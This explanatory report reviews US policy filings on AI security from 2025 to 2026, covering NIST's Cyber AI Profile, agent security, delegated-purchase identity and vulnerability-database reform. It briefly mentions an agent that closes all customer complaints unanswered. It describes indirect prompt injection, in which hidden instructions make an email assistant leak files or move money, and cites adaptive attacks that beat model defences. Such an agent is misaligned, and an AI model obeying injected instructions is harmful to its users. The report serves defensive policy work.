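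The U.S. Copyright Office has since begun its next three-yearly review, the *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, which covers exemptions that would run from October 2027 to October 2030. There was no AI exemption to renew, so anyone who wanted one had to file a new petition by August 24, 2026. The Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on October 28. It is unclear whether the Council petitioned.

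A second attempt at an exemption would need different evidence, because more examples of suspended accounts would probably fail again. The Register's reasoning leaves more room for research blocked by an unmistakable lock, such as encryption on a device that contains AI. Ayers's Blu-ray player would be such a case, but in 2024 the supporters had no example of anyone trying to do that research. It is also the kind of exemption the film and games industries would oppose most strongly.

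## Filings on AI cybersecurity guidance, agents and vulnerabilities, 2025 to 2026

On January 23, 2025, three days after revoking President Biden's AI order, President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan. NITRD, an office that coordinates federal computing research, asked for views on the plan in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). The request described the plan's aims as strengthening American "AI dominance" and sparing companies "unnecessarily burdensome requirements".

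The Hacking Policy Council filed on March 15, the last day. HackerOne, a Council member, also filed. In *HackerOne Comments on the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Cohen asked the government to encourage red teaming of high-risk systems before release and periodically afterwards, to fund places to do it, and to support standard ways of reporting AI flaws. Cohen also asked for safe harbors for researchers who report these flaws.

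The plan, which the White House issued on July 23, evidently did not settle the question of legal protection. It called for asking the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did so in September. In reply, Cohen (2025) asked OSTP to lead an effort across agencies to establish "clear legal protections" for good-faith AI research. The Council had made the same request in 2023, but Cohen (2025) presented it as a way to remove a barrier to innovation. The argument had some chance of being considered, because OSTP (2025) had written that AI's benefits could not come from "complete de-regulation".

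### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST continued to write voluntary guidance. Its widely used Cybersecurity Framework lists the results that a security programme should achieve, grouped under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A "profile" adapts the list to one industry or technology, and in early 2025 NIST was collecting comments on a concept paper for an AI profile.

The Cybersecurity Coalition liked the idea. In describing its comments, West and Kotz wrote of a "broad consensus that AI is software" and argued that many of the framework's methods carry over easily to AI. In their view, AI raises new security problems but doesn't necessarily require organisations to change their basic approach. They also expected more organisations to adopt a profile if it built on a framework those organisations already used.

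Most of this applies to the email assistant described earlier. The company running it should still know which files it can open, keep a record of what it sends, and update the software around it. The comparison with ordinary software is weaker for repairs. A programmer can usually fix a flaw in a conventional program by changing the faulty line, but nobody can identify a line in a language model that makes it follow a stranger's hidden instructions, and a model trained to ignore one wording may still follow another.

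NIST then published a draft profile and took comments until January 30, 2026. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the draft covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each item in the framework, NIST added points specific to AI and a proposed priority. NIST deliberately avoided defining AI narrowly, so the draft applies to recommendation engines as well as chatbots and agents.

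The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law published a summary of both coalitions' comments. The Cybersecurity Coalition supported the draft and thought it reflected many of its earlier suggestions, but wanted it to cover more of what happens after a system goes into use. For example, a company might approve an email assistant in January and connect it to its payment system in June. A hidden instruction that could only have made the assistant leak a file in January could then make it move money, even though the model is the same. A single review before launch would miss this, so the Coalition asked NIST to emphasise continuous monitoring and reassessment.

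The Coalition also found that the draft referred to other NIST documents, including the AI Risk Management Framework and the Privacy Framework, without properly explaining how they fit together. It wanted governance to run through the whole programme, because organisations have to keep adapting their controls as the technology changes. It also thought the draft needed more on AI agents, particularly on how a computer system can tell an agent's identity from a person's.

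As in 2024, the Council asked NIST to separate security from trustworthiness. This time it argued that organisations find, confirm, fix and disclose the two kinds of flaw differently, so a disclosure policy might need a separate process for each. The Council also described red teaming as a way to find misuse and other behaviour with security implications, as well as vulnerabilities.

The Council also requested protection for researchers doing "authorized, good-faith testing". Its 2023 and 2024 requests were broader, covering people who had not asked permission. The newer wording comes from the Center's summary and may not reflect a change of position, since a company with a disclosure policy can authorise in advance anyone who follows its rules. Read literally, however, it would not protect a researcher whose target has no such policy.

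Both the Council and HackerOne supported bug bounties. HackerOne acknowledged that the draft included two of its three March 2025 recommendations, red teaming and disclosure policies, but complained that NIST had left out the third, bounties. It proposed adding bounties to the framework's item on risks that outsiders report. It argued that they are especially good at finding hidden-instruction attacks and data leaks, because many people keep testing the system while it is in use.

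The omission seems less serious than HackerOne suggested, though its argument for bounties is reasonable. The framework lists outcomes, and a disclosure policy already gives outsiders a way to report flaws. Paying them brings in more reports, which helps a company with enough staff to handle them but may overwhelm one without. NIST also called the document an "Initial Preliminary Draft" and asked for feedback for later versions, so it could still add bounties.

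### What is new about agents

In a separate inquiry in January 2026, NIST (2026) asked for information on how to secure AI agents, systems that act on their own by running code, sending messages or making purchases. The request came through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute. Its concerns included "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads, such as a stranger's email, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. For instance, an agent told to clear a backlog of customer complaints might close them all unanswered.

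The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also summarised its coalitions' replies to this request. The Cybersecurity Coalition called agentic AI an evolution of AI, "not a new paradigm", and wanted NIST to build on existing standards and focus on what is unique to agents.

The Coalition listed several ways that agents "break traditional assumptions". Ordinary software usually works within a well-defined environment, whereas an agent may plan a series of actions across several systems with different levels of trust between them. An agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach, so assessing that risk requires knowing its permissions and connections. Agents also act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in the usual way. The Coalition wanted organisations to log what agents do and keep the ability to intervene. It also considered "black box" outputs unacceptable when an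 agent's decisions affect the physical world. That is a demanding standard, since nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular output.

The two positions are compatible if "evolution" means that guidance on agents belongs in NIST's existing documents, since NIST could add it there however different agents are. "Evolution" is less convincing as a description of the technology. Access controls generally assume that a program will use its permissions as its developers intended. The email assistant is allowed to read files and send email, so when a stranger gets it to send a confidential file, every step passes the access check. Applying the same control more carefully won't fix this. Someone has to limit which actions the assistant can combine, or require it to get a person's approval first.

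The Coalition advised testers to try attacks that unfold over several steps or move from one connected system to another. It reported that companies' AI systems often fail within minutes in adversarial tests. It also asked NIST to issue guidance early and revise it often.

### Authorising one purchase

The Better Identity Coalition wanted NIST to begin with identity. A shop's website needs to distinguish between a human customer, an agent authorised by the customer, and a malicious bot. Existing bot detection tries to block all automation, so it is little help in recognising authorised agents.

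In a November 17 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), senators wrote that unauthorised AI agents had accessed customer accounts at major US banks, and that the banks sometimes couldn't tell whether an agent was working for the customer.

The Better Identity Coalition proposed letting people give an agent authority for a specific task, with limits that other systems can enforce and proof that they can check. Suppose Ruth wants an agent to buy her one pair of running shoes for no more than $120. The easy way is to give the agent her password for the shop, where she has saved her card. But this looks to the shop like Ruth logging in, so it has no reason to object if the agent orders ten pairs, changes the delivery address or reads her order history.

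With limited delegation, Ruth would keep her password. The coalition did not prescribe a design, but one could work as follows:

1. Ruth logs in to her bank and approves a purchase at this shop, up to $120, for delivery to her home, within 24 hours.
2. The bank issues a digital permit with those limits. The permit names the agent by a cryptographic key, and the bank signs it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
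3. The agent gives the shop the permit and uses its own secret key to prove that it is the agent named there.
4. The shop checks the bank's signature, the price and the address. The bank then pays once and cancels the permit.

A thief who copies the permit can't use it without the agent's secret key. If a page on the shop's site contains hidden instructions to buy a $900 watch, the agent may try, but the payment will fail.

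The permit can't guarantee that the agent chooses well. Hidden text could steer it towards a bad pair of shoes at $115, and every check would pass. The coalition therefore also asked for records that separate what the person intended from what the agent did. Here, the records would show that Ruth authorised up to $120 and that the agent chose the shoes. They would help settle disputes about what happened, but someone would still have to decide whether Ruth, the shop or the agent's developer should bear the loss.

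### How the other filings compare

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviews the more than 80 substantive comments NIST received on agents. Its list of filings includes those from Cisco, Intel and Microsoft but none from the Center's two coalitions, so the comparison here does not come from that paper.

The Cybersecurity Coalition's main request, that NIST extend its existing frameworks, was the most common one, shared by Amazon, Microsoft, CSET and many others. Many filers nevertheless considered agents categorically different from both ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning with memory, delegated authority and the ability to take many steps at machine speed. The Coalition was therefore fairly typical in wanting to build on existing frameworks while being alarmed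 about agents. It differed mostly in emphasis, by calling agents an evolution.

Other filers were more specific about hidden instructions, which they generally regarded as the greatest threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike, the Frontier Model Forum and the software company Elastic all argued for at least one fixed rule outside the model that the model cannot override, such as the $120 limit on Ruth's permit. Some filings cited research in which attackers who adapted to a model's defences got past them more than 90 percent of the time. This is good evidence against relying on the model to refuse, and it also limits how much a security team can rely on the idea that "AI is software".

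Many other filers, including Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and the OpenID Foundation, shared the Better Identity Coalition's view that agents should have their own verifiable identities. Filers broadly agreed that NIST's digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete. Several promoted their own technology for identifying agents.

Wallsten and Oh Lam warned that if NIST picks one design for agent identity, every other firm will have to build around it, and the firm behind the design will gain a lasting advantage. They doubted that making the standard voluntary would help much, because a court may treat it as the measure of reasonable care in a negligence case, a federal agency may write it into its contracts, and an insurer may require it. Crowell & Moring made a similar prediction about the Cyber AI Profile. It added that the Pentagon, which often requires suppliers to follow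 NIST's security standards, would probably consider the profile when writing its own AI security rules.

They were concerned about what might happen once NIST had chosen. They did not think any one firm was close to controlling the outcome. The filings came from model developers, cloud companies, identity vendors and others, and no part of the market was concentrated enough for one company to dictate the rules.

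That choice may be hard to avoid. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked for "technology-neutral" guidance, which is possible for advice such as "log what the agent does". Ruth's permit, however, only works if her bank, the agent and the shop all use the same format. NIST could allow several formats, but then each shop would have to support all of them. It could also leave the choice to the market, where the largest companies might make it.

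### The vulnerability database

The Council's next AI filing to NIST concerned the National Vulnerability Database, a long-standing public catalogue of known flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has an identifier so that everyone knows they mean the same one, and NIST has traditionally added details such as a severity score and the affected products. According to Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It*, thousands of organisations rely on the database to decide what to fix first.

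The Hacking Policy Council was worried about NIST's vulnerability database before AI became the main reason to reform it. In a May 2024 paper, it blamed old administrative and technical problems for a "serious degradation" in the service and called the database's path unsustainable (quoted in Livesay, 2024, *Hacking Policy Council advocates for improvements to NIST vulnerability database*).

On August 12, 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for the age of AI. Language models were getting better at finding and exploiting large numbers of flaws, and CyberScoop reported that NIST considered periodic scans and manual repairs increasingly inadequate. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* also presented AI as an opportunity to automate more of the work.

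ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes that NIST asked whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough. They might not be for the email assistant. If it runs on an online model that the developer changes every few weeks, a product name and version number may not identify what was vulnerable. A flaw's severity also depends on whether the company has connected the assistant to a lunch menu or a payment system. In the proceeding on agents, Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network had asked for a similar catalogue for AI flaws.

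NIST had meanwhile decided to add fewer details to entries. One person ITPro interviewed proposed letting software vendors, researchers and other qualified contributors supply the details, with NIST combining the results. This would spread the work, although vendors would have a reason to give flaws in their own products low scores.

The Council filed its comments on October 13, the deadline. NIST had already included vulnerability disclosure programmes, the Council's usual subject, in its outline of a new system, according to *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026). As more outside researchers use AI, the number of reports should rise, and those reports would be less useful to everyone else if the catalogue couldn't keep up.

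### The superintelligence task force

In late 2026, the Hacking Policy Council published an appeal to a "Task Force" that was just beginning its work on securing superintelligence. The Council asked the Task Force to protect legitimate security research in its recommendations and to deal directly with the Council and the research community.

This is almost certainly the Super Intelligence Force, a federal body that President Trump announced on October 4. The senators who wrote about AI agents and banks addressed it as the "Super Intelligence Task Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump did not at first say what powers it would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it had adopted a charter by mid-October, and *Super Intelligence Force starts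 work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had told AI companies to report incidents.

The first request was probably partly a response to an executive order from June 2026. According to HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order*, the order told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against people who use AI to break into computers. Researchers also use AI to look for ways into computers, so HackerOne wanted the enforcement guidance to protect them explicitly. HackerOne's own voluntary safe harbor could not do this because it does not bind prosecutors. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy does bind them, but it predates both the order and most AI research of this kind.

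The second request concerned who would be consulted. The task force's job includes carrying out an accord between the White House and six leading AI developers. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards. Developers could then set the terms on which outsiders test their models, as they already do through their terms of service. The senators wanted the task force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, and suggested that NIST work with academic researchers and independent security experts on standards for defensive AI tools.
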